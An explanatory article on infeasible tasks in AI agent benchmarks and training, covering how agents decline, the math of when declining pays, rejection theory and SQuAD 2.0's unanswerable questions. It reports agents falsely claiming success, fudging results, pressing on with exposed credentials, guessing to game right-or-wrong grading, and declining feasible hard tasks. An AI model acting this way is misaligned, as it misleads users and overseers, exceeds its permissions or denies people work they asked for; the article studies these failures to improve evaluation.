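# Infeasible tasks in agent training and benchmarks, and how agents learn to give up

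## What makes a task infeasible and what it means to give up

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a mouse and keyboard, to carry out a task over many steps. People ask agents to book flights, repair programs and change settings on a phone. Some of these requests are impossible because the web page does not contain the information needed, the program lacks the feature, or the request contradicts itself. An *infeasible task* is one that no agent could complete properly with the information, tools and permissions provided.

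An agent should *decline* such a task, which means ending it by reporting that it is impossible or, if the task is a question, by answering "I don't know". Developers put infeasible tasks into benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and training data on purpose, and more get in by accident. The main question is whether agents learn from them to recognize infeasible tasks or to declare any hard task infeasible.

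### How an agent works through a task

An agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one inside Codex, OpenAI's software agent. A program called the harness sends the model a text containing the user's request and a list of tools. The model then either requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder, or writes a message to the user. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the text and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of calls. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user, which may be an answer or a follow-up question.

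Agents that use websites go through the same cycle. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark built from working copies of a shop, a forum and other sites. The agent observes the page address, the open tabs and the content of the current page. It acts by clicking, typing or moving between pages, and each action changes the site and produces a new observation. The agent never sees the whole site at once, so the fact that makes a task infeasible may be on a page it has not opened.

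How a run ends matters for studying how agents give up. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, gives the agent two final actions, DONE for when it judges the task finished and FAIL for when it judges the task infeasible. If the agent chooses neither, the run ends at a step limit, which was 15 steps in the paper's experiments. *SynWeaver* (2026), a method for generating training tasks for web agents, uses a single "stop" action both for an infeasible task and for an agent that has stalled, so a reader can't tell from a log ending in "stop" which of the two the agent thought applied.

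*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark about when agents should not act, gives an agent credit for declining only if it explicitly refuses or asks for clarification. An agent that silently stops halfway gets no credit, and neither does one that voices doubts but performs the action anyway.

### How an agent learns from outcomes

Developers commonly improve agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task and receives a score, and training then adjusts the model to make it more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts. An *outcome reward* is a score that depends only on the final result, typically 1 for success and 0 otherwise. *T1* (2026), a report on a command-line agent, lists the parts of a training task: an instruction, a saved computer environment, a verifier hidden from the agent, and a reference solution. The verifier is a program that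 checks the result. A reference solution that runs and passes these checks also shows that the task is feasible.

*Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used form of this training, group-relative policy optimization. The agent makes *n* attempts at the same task. Each attempt earns 1 if it passes every hidden test and 0 if it fails any. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt out of eight succeeds, the success gets an advantage of √7, about 2.6, and each failure gets about −0.4.

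If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the agent learns nothing from the task at that step. How often this happens depends on the *solve rate* *p*, the probability that a given agent completes a given feasible task. A group contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A *hard task* is a feasible task that a given agent usually fails. For a hard task with a solve rate of 5%, the formula gives 34% for groups of eight and 81% for groups of 32. For an infeasible task, *p* is zero, so the result is zero for any group size (unless some attempt fools the verifier). Hard and infeasible tasks can therefore look alike, since all eight attempts fail every time on the infeasible task and about two times in three on the hard one.

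Some developers instead reward agents for the fraction of tests passed. Pu and colleagues argue against this because it may reward partial progress in a wrong direction. The objection is stronger for infeasible tasks, because some of the tests may still be passable, and the reward then favours the attempts that pushed on furthest.

A plain outcome reward also gives no credit for declining. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes the usual scheme for short questions, in which a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an admission of uncertainty earns zero. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) criticizes common benchmarks for the same reason. On a four-choice test, a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average, while an abstention earns none.

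Xie and colleagues instead reward both success and choosing FAIL on an infeasible task. If an agent were trained with this reward, declining would score higher than trying on infeasible tasks, so the agent would learn to decline more often. Training would discourage declining only on feasible tasks that at least one attempt solves, because when every attempt in the group fails a hard feasible task, declining and trying both earn zero.

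### Infeasible is not the same as hard

Whether a task is feasible depends on the task and its environment, whereas success also depends on the agent. The two are easy to confuse, and *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) separates them in its formal definitions.

An agent operates a drawing program with mouse and keyboard. The program can save a drawing as SVG, a web graphics format, through a command three menus deep, but it has no command for DXF, an engineering drawing format. One user asks for an SVG file and another asks for a DXF file. In each case, the agent checks the formats in the save dialog and tries a few other menus. After ten clicks, its history looks the same for both tasks, with ten screens that don't offer the requested format.

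Yet the SVG request is feasible. An agent that knows the program will finish it in four clicks, while a weaker agent may have a solve rate of 5%. The DXF request has a solve rate of zero for every agent, present or future. The ten failed clicks are some evidence that a request is infeasible, because failure is a little more likely when success is impossible, but this evidence is weaker for a weaker agent. The agent could get better evidence by going through the menus one by one or reading the program's manual. Both take steps, and an agent that has clicked the same wrong button ten times has gathered very little of this evidence.

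Feasibility also depends on what else the agent can use. If the computer has a second program that converts SVG to DXF, the DXF request becomes feasible by a longer route. This makes it hard to create infeasible tasks by removing things. A task that involves a payment becomes infeasible without the payment tool, according to *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), but many other changes only make a task harder, because the agent can switch to another tool or plan. Under the strict rule that Liu and colleagues apply, a task to forward an email still counts as feasible if the forwarding tool is broken but the agent can read the message and send it as a new email.

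The word "properly" in the definition rules out a different kind of longer route. An agent could save the drawing as SVG, change the file extension to ".dxf" and report success. A weak verifier might accept the file, but the user would still have no DXF drawing.

### Kinds of infeasibility

**Missing information** can make a task infeasible. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email "the patient's record" without naming the patient. Even if the agent guesses the right patient, it has not properly completed the task. In question answering, the equivalent is the *unanswerable question*, whose answer the given text or data does not determine. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (Asai and Choi, 2020) examined search-engine questions, each paired with a Wikipedia article. One asked when the second season of a television series came out on DVD, a date that is easy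 to find elsewhere but is not in the paired article.

Missing information is a special case because someone may be able to supply it. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), annotators remove three to five critical details from each task and give the agent a tool for asking a simulated human about them. The tool makes an otherwise infeasible task feasible for an agent that asks the right questions. Where the setting allows questions, asking is therefore a third option besides attempting the task and declining it.

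**Missing feature or tool.** The DXF request is one example. In another, from *VenusBench-Mobile* (2026), a benchmark of phone tasks, a user asks for an app's colour theme to be changed to black, but the app has no black theme. The agent should report that the colour is unavailable. In the benchmark's example of a wrong response, the agent says that the theme is now black.

Some tasks are infeasible because the agent has the necessary tool but isn't permitted to use it for that purpose. Bolin explains that the text that starts a Codex session includes the folders the agent may write to and the rules on network access. If those rules forbid network access, a task that needs a download is infeasible. Zhou and colleagues gave their simulated website users different roles and permissions, so whether an agent may delete a scammer's reviews depends on whose account it holds. There may well be a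 technical way around such limits, but using it is not a proper completion of the task. Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's investigation of a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An agent acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorized, but the activity continued. OpenAI listed persistence on apparently impossible tasks among the patterns that contributed to the incident.

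**A request can be contradictory or underspecified.** *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to click the delete button to save a file. No action satisfies both parts of that instruction. Liu and colleagues give the example "Clean up my Gmail", which is underspecified because archiving, deleting and unsubscribing would all satisfy it, and only the user knows which is meant.

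Some tasks are infeasible because the request rests on a **false premise**. Asai and Choi found a search query about which Harry Potter film came out in 2008. None did, because the studio had moved the release to 2009. In a terminal task by Chen and colleagues, the user wants to recover eleven records, but only five ever existed.

A broken environment can make a task infeasible. For example, an agent cannot finish a four-step job if the third tool always returns an error and nothing can replace it. Environments can also break over time. *SynWeaver* excluded an existing benchmark's tasks on two travel sites because they no longer worked.

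Signs that a task is infeasible appear at different points. A contradiction, an ambiguity or a missing name is visible in the request itself. The agent can spot a missing tool before starting work if it has a complete list of its tools, and it can learn its permissions early if the harness states them. It usually discovers a false premise only by checking, and a broken tool only by trying it. In 166 of the 263 task pairs that Liu and colleagues built, the reason to stop is visible in the request or the tool list, while in the other 97 it appears in tool results. Programs with menus and buttons show the features they have but seldom list the ones they lack, so the agent has to search for a DXF command, for example, and infer from the results that there isn't one.

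The definition excludes two related cases. The first is a task that an agent could carry out but should not, or should not yet, such as emptying a folder whose files are labelled "do not delete". Liu and colleagues include such cases among their reasons not to act, but the task is possible, and the reason not to do it is the harm it could cause. The second is a feasible task mislabelled as infeasible. Asai and Choi found questions marked unanswerable only because an annotator had overlooked the answer in the article.

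### Two errors

An agent can face a feasible or an infeasible task, and it can attempt the task or decline it.

| | The agent attempts the task | The agent declines the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Feasible task** | Right decision, though the attempt may fail | *False give-up* |
| **Infeasible task** | *False continue* | Right decision |

A *false give-up* is declining a feasible task. A *false continue* is carrying on with an infeasible task, or claiming to have finished it. An honest but failed attempt at a hard but feasible task is neither, because the agent was right to try.

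False continues take several forms. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) reports agents that invent buttons that are not on the screen, fill in the wrong fields, skip the impossible step or report success early, when they could have reported the problem. Huang and colleagues also saw agents mention the conflict in their reasoning and then click anyway. An agent can therefore recognize that a task is infeasible and still not decline it, and the table records only whether it declines.

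Completion rate and refusal rate, the two most obvious scores, don't show whether an agent gives up on the right tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 80 feasible and 20 infeasible tasks, and three agents each complete 40 of the feasible ones. Agent A attempts everything and invents results for all 20 infeasible tasks. Agent B declines exactly the 20 infeasible tasks. Agent C declines 20 feasible tasks that it finds hard and invents results for the infeasible ones. All three have the same completion rate, and B and C also have the same refusal rate, although every one of C's refusals is a false give-up. Distinguishing B from C requires counting refusals on feasible and infeasible tasks separately.

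*Paired tasks* make the count more precise. Each pair has a feasible task and an infeasible version that differs in one decisive condition. Liu and colleagues use a similar design, though some of their pairs differ in whether the task is harmful, not in whether it is feasible. They give credit only when the agent decides correctly on both halves, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%. An agent that acts at random with probability *q* gets a pair right with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 25%.

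Both errors are common. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues found that an agent built on GPT-4 wrongly called 54.9% of feasible web tasks impossible. In 2026, Huang and colleagues tested agents that succeeded on more than 70% of feasible instructions on average, but on fewer than 10% of infeasible ones, where the correct action was to terminate. The two studies used agents and tests too different to show a trend, but a change that reduces one error can increase the other.

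In the drawing program example, an agent that recognizes infeasibility would keep looking for the SVG command, and would decline the DXF request once it had reason to believe that no DXF command exists. An agent that has learned to decline whatever is hard would give up on both requests after about ten failed clicks. If they were scored only on the DXF request, the two agents would earn the same score.

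## How the share of infeasible tasks sets the point of giving up

After ten failed clicks in the drawing program, the agent has to choose between opening another menu and reporting that the export is impossible. Which option has the higher expected score depends on how likely the task is to be infeasible, how likely the agent is to succeed if it continues, and how many points each outcome earns. Before the agent clicks anything, the share of infeasible tasks determines how likely its task is to be infeasible. An ideal agent knows these quantities and always takes the better option. Trained agents fall short of that, but training reinforces whatever scores well, so it pushes them toward the ideal agent's choices.

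### How much a failure shows

Suppose that a share *q* of tasks is infeasible, and that each try at a feasible task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the other tries. (Here *p* is the chance per try within a run, so the solve rate for a run of *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.) An infeasible task always remains unsolved after *n* tries, and a feasible one remains unsolved with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the probability *P* that the task is infeasible after *n* failures:

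*P* = *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ)

After five failures, the values are:

| Chance of success per try | Share of infeasible tasks 5% | Share of infeasible tasks 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 24% | 72% |
| 0.05 | 6% | 36% |

If 50 of 1,000 tasks are infeasible and 30% of tries at the feasible ones succeed, about 160 feasible tasks are still unsolved after five tries each. The infeasible tasks then make up 50 of the 210 unsolved tasks, or 24%. If only 5% of tries succeed, about 735 feasible tasks are still unsolved after five tries, and the infeasible ones make up 6% of the unsolved tasks.

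Each failure multiplies the odds that a task is infeasible by 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that a try succeeds on a feasible task. This factor is 1.43 when *p* is 30% and 1.05 when *p* is 5%. If the agent starts from a 5% share of infeasible tasks, it needs nine failures to think infeasibility more likely than not in the first case and 58 in the second. When tasks are hard, a handful of failures therefore barely changes the agent's estimate, which stays close to the share it started with. Two equally capable agents with identical click histories should then disagree about whether a task is feasible if one learned from a set with 5% infeasible tasks and the other from a set with 30%.

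The agent also needs an accurate estimate of its own success rate, because an agent that overestimates it will conclude too early that a task is infeasible. If 30% of tasks are infeasible and the agent's attempts at feasible ones succeed 5% of the time, the probability that a task is infeasible after five failures is 36%. An agent that believes its success rate is 30% will put that probability at 72%.

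### Tries that depend on each other

Real tries are rarely independent. An agent that misunderstands a menu will probably misunderstand it again. In an extreme case, the agent solves 30% of feasible tasks on the first try and can never solve the other 70%. Its average chance on a first try is still 0.3, but failures after the first give no further evidence that a task is infeasible. After five failures, the probability of infeasibility is only 7% if 5% of tasks are infeasible, compared with 24% for independent tries. If 30% of tasks are infeasible, it is 38% instead of 72%.

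Most cases lie between these two, but the effect is always in the same direction. If feasible tasks differ in difficulty and the agent can't see which are hard, the average of (1 − *p*)ⁿ across tasks is at least as large as the value for a task of average difficulty. More feasible tasks then remain unsolved after a run of failures than the simple formula predicts, so the failures are weaker evidence that a task is infeasible.

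Failed attempts are stronger evidence that a task is infeasible when the agent searches systematically. Suppose 5% of tasks are infeasible because the command they need doesn't exist, and in the rest the command is equally likely to be in any of ten menus. Suppose also that the agent always notices the command when it opens the right menu. If it opens menus at random, sometimes repeating itself, it should estimate a 13% chance that the task is infeasible after ten failures. If it opens each menu once, it can be certain after ten. But if it overlooks the command one time in ten in the right menu, it should estimate only a 34% chance after opening all ten menus once.

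### When declining pays

Suppose that completing a feasible task and correctly declining an infeasible one each earn 1 point, a failed attempt or a false continue earns 0, and a false give-up costs *c* points. Let *s* be the chance that carrying on succeeds if the task is feasible. The expected scores are:

- declining: *P* − (1 − *P*)*c*
- carrying on: (1 − *P*)*s*

Declining pays when *P*/(1 − *P*) > *s* + *c*.

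OSWorld's scoring of the FAIL action matches the case *c* = 0, since a false give-up scores zero, the same as a failed attempt. Suppose 5% of tasks are infeasible and an agent has failed the hard task from the table above five times, with one try left. The chance that the task is infeasible is then 6%, and *s* is 0.05. Under the rule, the agent should decline whenever that chance is above 4.8%. Declining has an expected score of 0.064, against 0.047 for trying again, so the agent does better by reporting the task as impossible even though it is 94% likely to be feasible.

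A cost for false give-ups changes this. With *c* = 1 the threshold rises to 51%, and the agent should carry on. The table gives the threshold for other cases:

| Chance that carrying on succeeds | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.8% | 35% | 51% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 44% | 57% |
| 0.9 | 47% | 58% | 66% |

With no cost, the threshold is ten times as high for an easy task as for a very hard one, but with a cost of 1 it stays between a half and two thirds. The cost therefore makes the agent more cautious and also makes its decision depend mostly on whether the task is feasible, whereas without the cost it depends heavily on whether the agent is good at the task.

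Suppose an agent cannot tell whether a given task is infeasible and knows only the overall share of infeasible tasks, *q*, and its own chance of success. With *c* = 0, it should decline every task on which its chance is below *q*/(1 − *q*). That threshold is about 5% when the share is 5% and 43% when the share is 30%. At a 50% share, the agent should decline every task. With *c* = 1, it should decline nothing until infeasible tasks outnumber feasible ones. This is the formal argument that agents may learn to give up on hard tasks when developers want them to give up only on infeasible ones. When the share is high and false give-ups carry no penalty, an agent can earn a good score by declining tasks based on difficulty alone.

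The rule compares declining with carrying on to the end. An agent that can see that a try has failed can also try once more and then decline. That extra try raises its expected score by (1 − *P*)*p*(1 + *c*), which is always positive, so the ideal agent would use all its tries before declining unless the developer penalizes long runs. Suppose the agent loses 0.05 points per try, *c* is 0 and 5% of tasks are infeasible. On a task where tries succeed 5% of the time, the first try adds only 0.0475 points to the expected score before the penalty, so the agent declines without trying. Where tries succeed 30% of the time, it declines only after 13 failures. A penalty on tries also makes the agent give up soonest on the hardest tasks, where a failure is the weakest evidence that the task is infeasible.

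### The theory of rejection

Research on when a machine should refuse to decide is much older than language models. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described an optimal rule for when a pattern recognition system should reject an unclear input instead of assigning it to a class. *Learning with Rejection*, a later paper, credits Chow with the first study of the trade-off between errors and rejections.

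*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* restates the model with one penalty for a wrong classification and another for a rejection. The system minimizes its expected penalty by rejecting an input when the expected penalty for classifying it is higher than the penalty for rejecting it. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for a rejection, the system should reject any input for which its best guess is less than 80% likely to be right.

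In this model a rejection carries the same penalty whatever the truth is. It resembles "I don't know", which makes no claim about the input, whereas "This task is impossible" makes a claim that the scoring in the previous derivation rewards only if it is true. A developer who gives agents a fixed reward *r* for any decline has set up Chow's problem, in which the agent should decline whenever its overall chance of success, (1 − *P*)*s*, is below *r*. This scheme deliberately treats impossible tasks and very hard ones alike, which is reasonable if the user only needs to know that the job isn't done. It is a poor way to teach an agent to report missing features, because a false report earns the same reward as a true one.

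### When the share changes after training

An agent that has learned from one share of infeasible tasks may meet a very different one in use. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, studied this problem for classifiers in general. Their opening example is a medical study that deliberately selects half its subjects from people with a disease. A model that learns from these subjects will overestimate the disease in a population where it is rare. The correction is to weight each class's probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. With two classes this is the same as

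new odds = old odds × (new prior odds ÷ old prior odds),

where the prior odds are those given by the share alone.

Suppose an agent was trained on tasks of which 30% were infeasible, and it now believes that a user's task is 70% likely to be infeasible. That is odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. The prior odds in training were 3 to 7, or 0.43. If only 3% of real users' requests are infeasible, the prior odds are now 3 to 97, or 0.031. Multiplying 2.33 by 0.031/0.43 gives corrected odds of 0.17, or a probability of 14%. Under the scoring with *c* = 1 and *s* = 0.05, the agent should have declined such a task in training but should carry on with it now. If it keeps its old belief and declines such tasks, it will be wrong 86% of the time.

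An agent with little experience of infeasible tasks will make the opposite error and carry on for too long on a benchmark that is full of them. If it learned to put the chance that a task is infeasible at 14% when 3% of tasks were infeasible, the same evidence should raise that chance to 70% when 30% are. SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, has a mild version of this problem. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) reports that about a third of its training questions and half of its test questions are unanswerable.

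Saerens and colleagues tried the correction on artificial data. They trained a small neural network on equal numbers of examples from two classes, then tested it on sets with varying proportions. When one class made up 10% of the test set, the uncorrected network classified 90.1% of cases correctly, and the correction raised this to 94.0%. As expected, the correction made no difference when the test set had equal proportions.

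The new share is usually unknown, but the same paper gives a way to estimate it. The procedure corrects every prediction using a guess at the share, averages the corrected probabilities to get a better guess, and repeats. In the test with a true share of 10%, it estimated 14.7%, and accuracy still rose to 93.6%. The method needs a batch of cases, so a developer with logs from thousands of runs could use it, but an agent working on a single request could not.

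The correction assumes that only the proportions change, and that infeasible tasks look the same in training and in use, as do feasible ones. Agent training can easily violate this assumption. If a developer makes infeasible tasks by removing buttons from web pages, and users' infeasible requests mostly contain false premises, multiplying the odds won't correct the agent's beliefs about which tasks are feasible. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows how much a change of material can matter. Moon asked models whether their own answers to factual questions were right, used graded answers to convert the replies into probabilities, and had a program withhold any answer whose probability fell below a threshold. Right answers earned one point and wrong ones lost three. When Moon fitted the conversion on trivia questions and applied it to a different question set, PopQA, the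 system answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if it had answered none.

### Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The discussion so far assumes that a correct decline earns a point, but on most benchmarks it earns nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a main reason why models keep inventing facts. The paper proves that under right-or-wrong grading, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer. It compares models to students who bluff on an exam.

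They also checked ten popular benchmarks. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. One of these is SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent's change to a program passes a set of tests, so an agent that reports it couldn't fix a bug scores the same as one that submits a broken fix. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate responses from 1 to 10, and even there an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair response containing invented facts. With search tools, guessing is still rewarded whenever the search finds nothing useful. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary, adds that some real questions are inherently unanswerable, so no model can reach perfect accuracy, but a model can avoid inventing answers by abstaining.

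The proof assumes that every abstention earns zero. A benchmark with infeasible tasks breaks that assumption, because declining is the right answer to some of its tasks and earns full marks. Right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing, but "this is impossible" is now one of the possible guesses, and it may well be the best one on a task the agent expects to fail. The same incentive to guess therefore leads to both invented answers and false reports of impossibility.

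Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions of existing benchmarks. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for an answer with probability *a* of being right is *a* − (1 − *a*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive exactly when *a* is above *t*. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. They argue that without a stated threshold, a cautious model and a bold one would each be best under some penalty, so there would be no way to say which was better. This is Chow's rule with a public rejection cost, and it has the same limitation for infeasible tasks. "I don't know" earns 0 whether the question has no answer or the model hasn't learned it, so the scoring discourages bluffing but doesn't teach a model to distinguish these cases.

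Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* accepts that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucinations but objects that they would harm the user experience. This is a dispute about *c*, the loss from declining something the model could have done. The loss is small when the alternative is a wrong medical dose and large when a user would happily check a rough answer. Kalai and colleagues concede that an ideal penalty would reflect real-world harm, which varies with the problem, the application and the users, but they defend stated thresholds as a workable substitute, even if the exact values are arbitrary.

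Another reply, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), questions how much the incentive explains. It points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes but don't separate them empirically. Its experiment compares questions about obscure but real things with unanswerable questions. The model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest response to each is different. The paper doesn't dispute the theory and presents this work as a complement to it. The two causes haven't been separated empirically for agents either. An agent that falsely claims to have exported a DXF file may be following an incentive to bluff, or it may not have noticed that the export failed.

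### Where trained agents depart from the ideal

Language models mostly fail to change their behaviour when told that the penalty for mistakes has risen, whereas an ideal agent would adjust immediately. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer and gain one point for a right one. On medical questions, the rate of "I don't know" stayed flat at every penalty, and from a penalty of 5 upward all the models would have scored better by never answering. On harder graduate-level science questions, some models did abstain more, but GPT-4o abstained only 21% of the time at the 100-point penalty, where a score-maximizer would answer only if it was more than 99% sure. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also found that models kept answering almost every question, even at penalties that called for widespread abstention.

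Moon looked for the reason by testing 12 versions of small open models on questions that all had answers. Adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention too, but abstention fell slightly, both with that line (by less than one percentage point) and without it. Moon then told each model how likely its answer was to be right, so that it didn't have to judge this itself. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.04. Larger models may do better. Moon cites a case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models did abstain more as the threshold rose, though at the 75% and 90% thresholds all four still scored lower than they would have by never answering.

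Applying the rule well requires good probability estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and it proposed separate thresholds for different classes. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, make a similar point about training. They rewarded a 14-billion-parameter model according to a confidence threshold, but such a reward, though it gives an incentive, "does not ensure that the model knows its true probability of success". Their reinforcement learning produced no consistent gains. A separate component trained to judge whether an answer was correct did help. On trivia questions, it allowed the system to answer 31% of the time instead of 20%, with fewer errors among the answers it gave. On a second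 dataset, the system still scored below a policy of never answering.

Training can also teach a cruder rule than the developer intended. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer only when its estimated chance of being right exceeded the stated threshold, using thresholds of 50% and 90%. At an untrained threshold of 30%, the model should have answered more questions than at 50%, but it answered fewer (17% compared with 31%). Telling it to reply in a few words raised the share it answered at a 75% threshold from 1% to over 90%. The model also chose which questions to answer no better than a policy based on other models' results on the same questions, and Moon concludes that it had learned "a difficulty prior rather than self-knowledge". Training on four thresholds removed most of the inconsistency, but telling the model to be brief still undid its abstention. A different model did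 seem to learn something about its own knowledge, but that result comes from a single training run.

That is a milder version of the confusion the derivation predicts. The model learned which questions are hard for models in general and used this in place of its own chance of success. An agent that has to judge infeasibility could even more easily mistake difficulty for it, since infeasible tasks and hard ones both produce a history of failures.

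Training also reinforces what the agent happens to do, rather than searching all possible policies for the best one. If an agent declines once in 500 attempts, only about 1.6% of groups of eight attempts will include a decline, so the agent will rarely receive even a generous reward for declining. This probably helps explain why Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, got up to 52% refusals from one starting model and under 2% from another with the same shares of unanswerable questions. The share determines what the ideal agent does, but a trained agent's behaviour also depends on what it did before training.

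Training combines the share of infeasible tasks, the scoring and the agent's own ability into a single tendency to decline, so no one can adjust for a different share afterwards by changing one number. One way around this is to train the agent to state its probability of being right and let a separate program decide whether to answer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a suitable reward by averaging the score over many possible thresholds for answering. The expected reward is highest when the model states its true probability, and the developer can then apply whatever threshold suits the users.

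When a task may be infeasible, an agent's overall chance of success isn't enough information. An agent may report a 5% chance because the task is certainly feasible but very hard for it, or because the task is 83% likely to be infeasible and the agent would have a 30% chance if it were feasible. If the share of infeasible tasks then falls from 30% to 3%, the correct estimate stays at 5% in the first case and rises to 22% in the second. A developer who sees only "5%" can't make that correction.

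## Unanswerable questions in reading-comprehension data

Much of what researchers know about mixing infeasible tasks into training data comes from reading comprehension, in which a model must answer a question using only a given text. In the extractive form, the answer is a span, a phrase the model copies from the text. If no span answers the question, the model should abstain.

### How models learned to guess

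The first version of SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, contained only answerable questions. Crowdworkers read a Wikipedia paragraph, wrote a question about it and highlighted the answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues argue that a model could therefore choose the span that looked most related to the question without checking whether the text supported it as the answer. Asked who the Norse leader was, for example, it could pick a person's name near the word "Norse". This usually works when every paragraph contains the answer, so training reinforces it just as it would reinforce careful reading.

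Some models of that period had no way to mark a question as unanswerable. BiDAF, a neural network, outputs one set of probabilities for the word where the answer starts and another for the word where it ends, so it always returns some phrase. *When to Fold'em* (2021) attributes BiDAF's poor results on unanswerable questions to this design.

Models that write their answers freely can have the same habit. In *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024) gave one such model, T5, passages that discussed the question and mentioned the correct answer but never connected the two. T5 abstained 0.4% of the time, copied the correct answer from the passage 71% of the time, and produced something that wasn't in the passage 27% of the time. When the researchers put a wrong name in the same position, T5 copied it 60% of the time.

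### The making of SQuAD 2.0

Rajpurkar and colleagues set two requirements for unanswerable questions so that a model could not spot them by shortcuts. The question had to be relevant to the paragraph, because otherwise a model could reject it by counting shared words. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the type the question asks for. If a question asks for a company and the paragraph names none, a model can abstain without understanding either. In one earlier dataset, 65% of the unanswerable examples had no plausible answer.

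For SQuAD 2.0, crowdworkers wrote up to five questions per paragraph that could not be answered from the paragraph alone. Each question had to mention people, places or things from the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer, which the worker highlighted. Workers saw existing SQuAD questions for inspiration. The instructions showed how to make "What is decentralization according to the United Nations Development Programme?" unanswerable by replacing the UN programme with "the local government". The dataset excludes questions from anyone who wrote 25 or fewer on an article, since many of these people had misunderstood the task and quit early.

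This produced 53,775 unanswerable questions, which the team combined with the old answerable ones to make SQuAD 2.0. One of the new questions goes with a paragraph on American conservation law that mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the treaty's name, which the paragraph doesn't give. A model that picks the most related phrase will answer "Bald Eagle Protection Act".

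| Part of SQuAD 2.0 | Questions | Unanswerable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 130,319 | 43,498 | 33.4% |
| Development | 11,873 | 5,945 | 50.1% |
| Test | 8,862 | 4,332 | 48.9% |

The share of unanswerable questions differs between the training set and the development and test sets because the team filtered their articles differently. Only 285 of the 442 training articles have unanswerable questions, and the team kept the other 157. It removed every article without unanswerable questions from the development and test sets.

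### Scores in 2018 and after

The three models in the original experiments estimated the probability that a question was unanswerable and abstained when it exceeded a threshold. For each model, Rajpurkar and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best score on the development set. This worked slightly better than taking the model's most probable output, and they suggest this may be because the share of unanswerable questions differs between the training and evaluation data. The correction for changed shares in the previous section supports this explanation, since a well-calibrated model trained on one third unanswerable questions should abstain on the test set once its estimate passes about one third, rather than one half.

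The main score, F1, measures how many words a model's answer shares with the correct one. On an unanswerable question, abstaining earns full marks and any answer earns zero. The best model scored 66.3 on the test set and humans scored 89.5. A program that always abstains scores 48.9, the percentage of questions that are unanswerable.

The same type of model had scored 85.8 on the original SQuAD, where every question was answerable. If it had kept that accuracy on the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 and never abstained, it would have scored about 44, less than the program that always abstains. As expected from the threshold in the previous section, declining every question is worthwhile when about half are unanswerable and false give-ups carry no penalty.

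Those scores are out of date. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) describes a 2019 system, built on the language model BERT, that scored 83. Asai and Choi report that several models had passed the human score by January 2021.

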